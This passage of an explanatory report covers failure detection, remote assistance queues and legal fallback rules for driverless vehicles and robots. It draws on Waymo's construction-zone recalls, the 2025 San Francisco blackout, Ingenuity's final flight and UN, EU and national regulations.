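where the brackets mean rounding up. With 39 runs and an *α* of 5%, for example, it is the 38th of the 39 peaks. The next successful run then has at most a 5% chance of crossing the threshold at any point.

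Using the camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 95.6% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.5% of successful ones. For the failures it caught, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. When the researchers trained the monitor four times from different random starting points, the detection and false-alarm rates averaged 93.4% and 4.7%. They induced 230 of the 320 failures themselves, for instance by blurring the image or making the gripper open, so the test covers mostly failures that someone had thought of.

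The limit on false alarms holds only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the runs used to set the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives a guarantee of the same type under this condition. The guarantee no longer applies once conditions change, and even when it does apply, it does not limit the number of missed failures.

A short delay means little without the other two figures. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can raise alarms quickly on average by flagging every run immediately, which makes it useless. Even a good delay may be too long for a fast vehicle. At 90 km/h, a car covers almost 25 metres in 0.98 seconds, before it starts to brake.

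Results for driving are much weaker. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. The monitor uses the network's internal values and its predictions of how other road users will move to estimate whether the planned path will bring the car within a metre of someone during the next three seconds.

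The researchers tested the monitor with four planners on recordings of real driving. When set to produce one false alarm every two minutes, it detected 33.6% to 54.0% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it detected 70.9% to 83.9%. An alarm counted as a detection if it came between three seconds before an episode and the episode's end, so some detections may have left little time to brake. These were research planners whose paths entered a new dangerous episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so the results are more useful for understanding the trade-off than for judging commercial cars. With only 50 minutes of test driving, the researchers could not measure a rate as low as one false alarm an hour.

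They also tried a common method that runs one planner several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. In a driving simulator, this method ranked a dangerous case above a safe one 50.35% of the time, about the same as chance.

The new monitor did better in the simulator, where Xiong and colleagues connected it to the brakes. In scenarios built to be dangerous, automatic braking cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Collisions with stationary objects fell from 36.6% to 0.6%. The collision rate in head-on scenarios fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%, because an oncoming vehicle can still hit a stopped car. These rates do not measure how often the car braked needlessly.

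Both experiments measured how well a monitor detects failures or imminent collisions. A vehicle can leave its ODD well before either occurs, or without either occurring, so the detection rate for ODD exits could be quite different.

### Why most alarms may be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the danger is. Xiong and colleagues set their monitor to catch half of the dangerous cases for one planner, both in the simulator and on recorded driving. About 50% of the simulator cases were dangerous, and 95% of the alarms were correct. On recorded driving, about 8% of the cases were dangerous and only 63% of the alarms were correct, although the monitor was about equally good at telling dangerous cases from safe ones in both settings.

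Unforeseen exits from a mature vehicle's domain should be far rarer than 8%. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shuttle has one such exit in every 1,000 hours of driving. Its monitor checks every 10 seconds, detects 95% of real exits and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary checks.

At 360 checks an hour, the monitor makes 360,000 checks in 1,000 hours. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% therefore produces about 360 false alarms, while the single real exit produces 0.95 true alarms on average. That is about 380 false alarms for each true one, so almost every alarm is false even though the monitor is right in 99.9% of ordinary checks.

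A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught every exit would still raise 360 false alarms for each true one. Cutting false alarms to 0.001% of checks would lower the ratio to about 4 to 1.

The designers could also require two alarms in a row before the shuttle stops. If errors in successive checks were independent, a false stop would require two one-in-a-thousand errors in a row, which would happen less than once in 1,000 hours. The rule would delay each stop by 10 seconds, in which the shuttle travels almost 70 metres at its top speed of 25 km/h. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because low sun that causes a camera error now will still be there 10 seconds later. Several false alarms may therefore belong to one stop. If each false alarm lasted a minute, the 360 would merge into 60 stops, which is still more than 60 for every real exit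 detected.

With the original figures, a strict halt rule would stop a healthy shuttle about once every 2 hours and 47 minutes. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each driving 10 hours a day, would make 360 needless stops a day, each with a request to the control room. Operators who have dismissed hundreds of these false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

Whether the rule is still worthwhile depends on how dangerous a stop is. Let *H* be the expected harm if the shuttle drives on through a real exit, and *h* the expected harm from one needless stop. If stopping prevents all of *H*, the rule reduces total harm only when

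0.95*H* > 360*h*

so driving on through an exit has to be about 380 times as harmful as a needless stop. At a quiet kerb, the rule could easily pass this test. In a freeway lane, where another vehicle may hit the stopped one, it could fail with exactly the same monitor.

Designers can reduce the conflict by having the system stop fully only for strong alarms and slow down for weak ones. False alarms then cause less disruption, so the threshold can be more sensitive. This works for a shuttle, but a machine in flight has fewer mild responses.

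### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity estimated its speed by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) says that engineers designed this system for flat, well-textured ground, such as ground with pebbles. The mission plan called for up to five flights over 30 days, but the helicopter made 72 over almost three years, and by the end it was in an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples.

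On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity took off on a short vertical hop, climbed to 12 metres and began to descend after 19 seconds. About 20 seconds after take-off, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Later photographs indicated that it had been moving sideways fast when it touched down. Investigators think it most likely struck the slope of a ripple and tipped, and that the sudden movement snapped all four rotor blades. According to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, a former chief pilot of Ingenuity, told a scientific meeting that the root cause was "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes.

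This exit was measurable, since software can count the features it is tracking. But an alarm at that moment would have left Ingenuity about 12 seconds and no obvious way to use them, since it needed a good speed estimate both to hover and to land.

A check would have been useful before take-off, and there had been a warning. On 22 December 2023, during Flight 70, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of smooth sand it had flown over. NASA's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* says that the navigation system had difficulty tracking this terrain, which led to a rough landing. A strict domain rule might then have grounded the helicopter. That would have kept it intact but ended its flying, because it was already surrounded by sand and any flight out would have started there. Ingenuity was experimental and had long outlived its planned mission, so the risk was easier to justify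 than it would be with passengers on board.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

In 2026, driverless taxis run by Waymo in US cities drove into freeway construction zones at speed, although they could have slowed or stayed out. Waymo describes two sets of events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered lanes with active construction.

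Waymo attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better detector can help with the first failure, but it does little for a car that detects a row of cones and ranks them below another hazard. A test that counts only detections would also miss this second failure.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events and then recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. According to the NHTSA report, the update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them more appropriate priority, and makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance if a car enters one. Information about planned closures is especially valuable because it can keep a car away from the ramp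 without relying on the car to interpret a sign, though it cannot help when a crew closes a lane without notice.

Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite the earlier corrective actions. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and it also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

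Days later the company issued two more recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They applied to all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can resume freeway service in California.

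## How long can a system wait for a human?

Waiting for a human is acceptable only if the response time is shorter than the holding time. For example, if the shuttle can stand safely in front of the cones for ten minutes, it can wait for an answer that takes effect after two.

Designers need to know how often the response time exceeds the holding time, because averages can hide dangerously long waits. If a control room answers 99 requests in ten seconds each and the hundredth in an hour, its average response time is about 46 seconds. If the vehicles have a holding time of ten minutes, one in a hundred still waits 50 minutes too long. The holding time can also shrink during the wait, for example when an ambulance turns into the street that a stopped car is blocking.

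### From problem to answer

Five delays separate a problem from its solution. The system has to detect the problem, and its request has to reach the control room, where it may wait until someone is free. That person has to understand the scene and choose an answer, and the answer has to reach the system. Response time includes every delay after detection.

Understanding a scene takes longer than reacting to a sound or a light. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants reconstructed the final scene as viewed from above. They placed the other cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants watched a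 monitor, as remote operators do, but they did not have to decide what to do. An operator looking at unfamiliar roadworks may well need more time.

Rushing the operator is risky too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a National Transportation Safety Board case in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

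### Signal delay and contact windows

The table shows one-way signal delays and how far a machine would move before its signal arrived. The two car delays are medians that Waymo reported in 2026, and the speeds are examples.

| Link | One-way delay | Machine | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to a control room in the US | 0.15 s | Car at 50 km/h | 2.1 m |
| Car in the US to a control room in the Philippines | 0.25 s | Car at 50 km/h | 3.5 m |
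| Sound through 10 km of water | 6.7 s | Underwater vehicle at 2 m/s | 13 m |
| Radio between the Moon and Earth | 1.3 s | Lander descending at 50 m/s | 65 m |
| Radio between Mars and Earth | 3 to 22 min | Rover at 4 cm/s | 7 to 53 m |

Underwater vehicles use sound because radio waves fade quickly in seawater. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so it takes longer to cross 10 kilometres of sea than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon. A question and its answer take twice the one-way delay. For Mars, the round trip is 6 to 44 minutes, plus the time people need to think about the problem. A rover can stand still for that long, but a lander cannot pause its descent.

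Some machines have no link for much of the time. A satellite in low orbit can reach a given ground station only during the ten minutes or so that it passes overhead. An underwater vehicle may have to surface before it can communicate by satellite. Engineers call the periods when a link is available contact windows.

If an underwater vehicle can communicate for only ten minutes every six hours, a problem that arises at a random moment will wait almost three hours on average for the next window, and nearly six at worst. If the operator then needs 20 minutes to find an answer, the window will close first, and the answer will be delayed by almost six hours. A faster signal would hardly help, but an operator who prepared answers to likely problems in advance could reply in the same window.

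### Remote assistance for robotaxis

On 3 February 2026 Senator Markey asked seven US companies how their remote assistance works. All seven refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Markey's office compared the signal delays that several of them reported. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported 100 to 140, with a worst case of 500. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the assistant and 80 to travel back. Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla provided neither an average nor a worst case.

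Markey's office considers these differences a safety risk because danger on the road can develop within tenths of a second. It cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance, in which the vehicle still brakes and steers itself.

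The concern applies most directly to Tesla, whose operators may drive a car themselves as a last resort. They have to start from a standstill, and the software limits them to 10 miles an hour (16 km/h). At that speed a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. For a stationary car that needs advice, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than the time its request may spend in a queue.

Companies also differ in what they promise when no answer comes. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe if an assistant does not respond "for whatever reason", which might mean pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Nuro's and Motional's letters make a narrower promise. They describe what their vehicles do when the connection fails, but a link can work while nobody is free to answer.

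Waymo's letter to Markey gives the most detail about staffing. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. Assistants take requests from a common pool rather than watching particular cars, and each exchange typically lasts seconds. The average time between a request and its answer, including signal travel, was "a matter of seconds", and the cars resolved the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answered.

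This arrangement is efficient as long as cars need help at different times. One evening less than two months before Waymo wrote the letter, many cars needed help at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, Smart Cities Dive reported.

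Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had been effective in smaller outages.

According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

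According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car en route and arrived 40 minutes late. Soon afterwards, another Waymo car completely blocked a street that a fire engine needed to reach a working fire.

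Emergency staff who tried to get cars moved also had to wait in a queue. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totalled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. When new rides stop, cars still have to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or a place to park, so the streets do not clear at once.

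Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Only 829 Waymo cars operated there during those hours, so some stopped more than once. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, mistakenly reported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

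Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could evidently handle such junctions in most cases. Dividing one total by the other would not give a failure rate, though, because some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The totals also do not show how long each stop lasted, since a stop of just over two minutes counts the same as one of an hour. At a hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

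The city's evidence has limits too. SFMTA acknowledges that the city's records are not designed to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that those effects are hard to separate from the blackout's. Dispatchers received about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and the large majority did not involve driverless cars. But staff busy with an emergency probably left many incidents unrecorded.

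### Why the backlog formed

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that experts at first suspected the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo attributed the incident to a backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

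Staff numbers alone may not explain it. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer in the three hours after 5 p.m., the control rooms would have received about 39 requests a minute, or one every 108 seconds for each of 70 assistants. People who usually answer within seconds should be able to keep up with that. However, the number available may have been far below 70, because the assistants also served other cities and Waymo's system assigns a request only to someone certified to handle that type. Cars stuck in traffic may also have sent requests for other reasons.

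The wait also depends on how a company manages its queue. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, writes that he has seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. He suggests that a poor system can cause spiralling delays, longer than a staff shortage alone would cause. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and if an assistant responds first to a car that is boxed in, that car still can't move until someone frees the one in front.

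Smith also questions whether a car that waits like this should be classified as Level 4. He argues that Level 3 may be more accurate if the car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

Such a backlog can form suddenly. In an example with invented figures, a company has 1,500 cars on the road and 50 assistants. Each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds, so the assistants can give 100 answers a minute in total.

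On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours, so the fleet sends 12.5 requests a minute. This keeps about six of the 50 assistants busy. Almost every car gets an answer in little more than 30 seconds, and the company might reasonably conclude that it has too many staff.

During a blackout, each car drives for only ten minutes after an answer before it needs another. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send 150 requests a minute, 50 more than the assistants can handle. The queue grows, but it does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If *w* is the time in minutes from request to answer, each car completes one cycle of driving and waiting every 10 + *w* minutes. The queue stops growing when the fleet sends exactly as many requests as the assistants can answer:

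1,500 / (10 + *w*) = 100

so *w* is 5 minutes. Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, then gives the number of waiting cars. It states that the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they spend there. Here that is 100 × 5 = 500 cars, a third of the fleet. If the lights all failed at once, more than 300 cars would be waiting after ten minutes and more than 400 after 20.

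The backlog in this example depends on how often the cars ask for help. If each car sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every 10, the fleet would send about 75 a minute and the lasting backlog would disappear. No car is broken, and every assistant works at full speed. Signal delay hardly matters, since moving the control room closer might save half a second out of five minutes.

The calculation could understate the problem on real streets because it treats the cars as independent. A car waiting at a junction holds up those behind it, which may then send requests of their own.

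### Neglect tolerance

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) uses the term "neglect tolerance" for how long a human can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. A robot that follows a corridor by itself can be ignored for longer than one that needs a new command at every door.

Neglect tolerance helps to estimate how many robots one person can manage, a number known as fan-out. If *N* is the neglect tolerance and *I* is the time a human needs to deal with one robot, the fan-out is

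*N* / *I* + 1

because the human can attend to *N* / *I* other robots before the first needs help again. In the blackout example, *N* is ten minutes and *I* is half a minute, so one assistant can manage 21 cars and 50 assistants can manage 1,050. The fleet has 1,500. On the ordinary day, *N* is 120 minutes and each assistant could manage 241 cars.

The same formula gives a rough limit for Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars to one assistant. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, each car could request help no more than about once every 21 minutes. Even that rate would require the requests to arrive one after another without overlapping.

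Estimates of how many drones one operator can supervise can be too high if they leave out waiting times. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these times to a simulation of one operator supervising several drones. The waits came from queues, from operators reorienting after switching drones, and from operators losing track of the situation. The predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

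Neglect tolerance measures performance and holding time measures safety, so the two can differ greatly. A shuttle waiting at a quiet kerb has stopped doing its job, so its neglect tolerance has run out, but its holding time may be hours. A car that drives into a closed lane without detecting a problem may seem to need no attention until it hits something.

### Shortening the wait

Waymo's changes after the blackout mostly reduce the number of requests or help staff react to them sooner. The company can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars request fewer confirmations at dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. With fewer checks, the cars must more often proceed without human confirmation at junctions where the company once wanted it.

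Waymo also told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many staff it had added, KQED reported. Zoox told Markey in its letter that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and, when they are overloaded, can reduce the number of robotaxis available, bring in more assistants or transfer sessions to another centre. Taking cars out of service reduces future requests, but it works best before a queue forms, while the cars can still drive away.

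A blackout marker does not help with other events that affect a whole fleet. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). By August, Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and they were still encountering situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

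California has set a time limit for one of the two queues, calls from police officers, firefighters and other first responders. A state law required companies to staff a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which these callers can reach a human within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* includes the same limit and lets local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. The limit does not apply to requests from the cars themselves.

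## What must a driverless vehicle do when it cannot continue?

The law in most places requires a driverless vehicle to stop itself without human help when it cannot continue. Lawmakers have decided much less about where it should stop and what happens if the stop endangers people.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. It issued two texts because countries certify vehicles in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in Europe. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative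 explained in a session report (reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

Neither text binds manufacturers yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* projected that the rules would enter into force within about a month. However, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The global technical regulation becomes law only where a country adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each participating country should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must explain why if it decides it cannot.

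The UN rules call a vehicle's fallback state a mitigated risk condition, still abbreviated MRC. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN drafting papers, a British paper from September 2026 discusses the reasons for entering an MRC: a collision, a fault, a remote command to switch the system off, an ODD exit, and a human user who fails to take over. The last applies to features that rely on a fallback user, roughly SAE's Level 3. Canada, several European countries and a road-safety group have since asked for a clearer rule requiring vehicles with these features to fall back by themselves if the user has too little time to take over safely.

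The rules do not specify how or where the vehicle should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that describes the result as a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. The guidance's examples range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking space. The World Forum is due to vote in March 2027 on the guidance, which will add no new obligations.

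After an ODD exit, a vehicle must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules while doing so. An earlier draft of the guidance suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard, and SAE International corrected this in April 2026. However, the vehicle only has to aim for a safe location, and the regulation does not define one. If the shuttle stopped in front of the cones when it could have turned into an empty side street, an inspector would find little in the text to show a breach.

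The rules are stricter after a collision. The draft required a vehicle to remain "stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected that this assumes an officer will soon be nearby. On a remote road at night, a car that could still move to the shoulder might have to wait in a traffic lane for a long time.

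### Which stops must a manufacturer report?

The UN rules require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical events, to send short-term reports on critical and other significant events, and to report periodically on wider trends. One reportable event is failure to achieve a necessary MRC. In April 2026, experts writing guidance on this item had to decide whether it covered a vehicle that stopped successfully in a dangerous place.

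SAE International's paper of 26 April, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), noted that the regulation requires no report when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC) in an "unsafe location", a term the regulation does not define. The regulation also requires no report when conflicts with other road users occur while the vehicle is in that condition. If a car stops just beyond a blind bend and three drivers swerve around it, then on this reading the manufacturer has no failure to report under this item, because the car reached its MRC.

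The experts largely followed SAE's reading in July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they removed the passage about the chosen stop location and postponed deciding what to do when that location may have contributed to a collision. A serious collision could still be reportable, since the draft's thresholds included injuries that need medical attention and vehicles that need towing. A near miss or a blocked ambulance would not meet those thresholds.

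The July text also gave a new example of failure, in which the system does not reach a safe state "in accordance with the manufacturers defined response" in its safety case. This is easier to check than a general standard of safety, but it lets the manufacturer choose the standard. If the safety case describes a stop in the lane as the planned response, a vehicle that stops in the lane meets that standard, even beside an empty shoulder. The main safeguard is that an authority can reject a poor plan when it assesses the safety case. In the United States, no authority currently makes that assessment before a vehicle goes on sale.

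Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wanted US crash reports to state whether the vehicle had left its domain, had begun to move to an MRC or had used remote assistance. It also asked for the distance driven, which is needed to turn crash counts into rates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned of duplicate reports and of thresholds low enough to capture trivial events, such as a tow needed only because a minor knock damaged a sensor. Neither proposal would have captured a dangerous stop that caused no crash.

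China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 regulates the stopping location directly. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and requires a Level 3 vehicle to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and to aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. The vehicle may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a similar rule for Level 4, which permits stopping in a safe area, at the roadside or in the current lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

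### When the link fails

The UN drafters left remote assistance and connectivity out of the first version of the rules and listed both as topics for later work. A British paper from October 2026 proposes considering new requirements for vehicles that do not receive expected remote support. Until such rules exist, the effect of a lost link depends largely on how the manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD). The shuttle's ODD includes a working data link, so the shuttle leaves its ODD when the link is lost and must fall back. A manufacturer that left connectivity out of the ODD could let the vehicle drive on.

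*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding European Union rules for fully automated vehicles. Its technical annex requires a vehicle that cannot continue to slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. The vehicle should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure, and must warn its occupants and other road users. A remote intervention operator may help if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one, but may not drive the vehicle. The safety concept, which the authority assesses, therefore covers what the vehicle does when it loses contact with that operator.

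Germany's Road Traffic Act is much more explicit. It requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a risk-minimising state if the radio link to its technical supervisor breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it. The technical supervisor is a person who can remotely switch off the driving function or approve a manoeuvre. The Act defines the risk-minimising state as a standstill in the safest place possible, with hazard lights on. The supervisor must then contact the passengers at once and take any steps needed to protect traffic, which may be difficult if the vehicle stopped because the link broke.

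Brettin and colleagues identify three other triggers in the Act: reaching a limit of the system, a technical fault that impairs autonomous driving, and reaching the edge of the approved operating area. They conclude that at this edge the Act probably requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre rather than a continued trip with a remote operator's help. Another provision covers a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, as the shuttle would by crossing a solid line to pass the cones. The vehicle must first enter the risk-minimising state, then suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to decide. It must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor orders it.

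A separate German regulation, in force since December 2025, covers vehicles that a human drives remotely. These vehicles must also bring themselves to a risk-minimising state when the connection fails, but according to Brettin and colleagues, no existing system serves only to minimise risk when this happens.

The United Kingdom is still writing its detailed rules, and the government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes vehicles with a person on board who can take over from those without one, which need a licensed operator. If the person on board ignores a request to take over, the vehicle must be able to deal with the situation safely. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in its automated driving vocabulary, applies the term to stopped remote-controlled vehicles as well as automated ones.

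The Law Commission's *Advice to Government on Remote Driving* (2023) treated loss of connectivity as a separate safety problem and considered how to reduce crash risk when remote driving fails. It advised that remote drivers should not be criminally liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. This protects a driver whose screen goes blank, but it makes the organisation's choice of network and backup braking more important, since the driver cannot change either.

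California's rules focus on keeping people in contact with the vehicle. Its 2018 rules for testing without a driver required manufacturers to certify that they had a two-way link to each vehicle and would monitor it continuously. The vehicle also had to be at least Level 4, meaning it could reach a minimal-risk condition without the remote operator. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to staff an emergency phone line and fit each vehicle with a device that lets emergency responders nearby speak to a remote human. The law also gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area after officials order it cleared, but a vehicle that has lost its link will not receive that instruction.

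These rules for failed links would have helped little during the San Francisco blackout, when the cars were connected but answers came late. Aurora's promise about its trucks covers both failed links and late answers. A legal duty could do the same by setting a maximum wait, after which a vehicle must move to a better stopping place, whatever caused the delay.

### Three ways to stop, and how to start again

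Where a vehicle can stop depends on which of its functions still work. ISO 23793-1:2024, an international standard for minimal-risk manoeuvres, distinguishes a straight stop, an in-lane stop and stops outside the lane. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the road. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lane markings. To stop outside the lane, it must change lanes or pull onto a shoulder, which requires detecting vehicles beside and behind it.

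The difference between the first two is greatest on a fast bend. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance *s* = *v*²/2*a* to stop. If it keeps going straight while the road curves with radius *R*, it ends up about

*s*² / 2*R*

to the side of its original path. With the EU's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared, a car at 100 km/h needs about 96 metres. On a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre it would finish 4.7 metres to the side, which is more than the width of a typical lane. The shuttle, travelling at 25 km/h on a much tighter bend with a radius of 100 metres, would finish only 18 centimetres to the side. A straight stop can therefore be a reasonable last resort for a slow vehicle and a dangerous one for a fast vehicle on the same road.

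Standards and laws also differ on how a vehicle may leave its fallback state. ISO 23793-1 requires human involvement before driving resumes. The EU regulation requires confirmation that the cause of the stop is gone, but accepts the driving system's self-check. China's standard lets a Level 3 system switch on again only after someone restarts the powertrain. At the UN, the British paper on MRCs lists among its open questions what the vehicle must do after stopping and whether the feature should switch off.

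Human confirmation guards against a faulty vehicle that passes its own checks and drives off, but it also adds to the queue in the control room. Suppose a faulty update stops all 1,500 cars in the earlier example, and each restart takes one of the 50 assistants 30 seconds. The last car would wait 15 minutes. If a proper check took five minutes, the last car would wait two and a half hours. An automatic restart makes more sense when the vehicle stopped for a cause it can measure reliably, such as rain, than when it stopped because of a damaged sensor.

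### The stop a vehicle can reach and the stop it should reach

Under the July guidance, a stop is measured against the manufacturer's own plan. This approach has a weakness that Bryant Walker Smith had already found in SAE's definition of Level 4. In the article published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he calls that definition circular, because a system that can only brake in its lane always meets it by doing so. The remedy is to compare the best stop the system can still reach (the attainable condition) with the stop a fully working system should reach (the expected condition).

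An investigator finds the expected condition by assuming that the same car is on the same road with a fully working driving system. If a deer destroys a car's sensors beside a wide, empty shoulder, the damaged system can only stop in the lane. A working system would have reached the shoulder, so the expected condition is a stop there. Other events give different results.

| Event | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Did the driving system fail? |
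|---|---|---|---|
| Driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| Blizzard blocks a narrow road | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| Deer destroys the sensors | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |
| Main power fails and the backup is inadequate | In the lane at best | On the shoulder | Yes |

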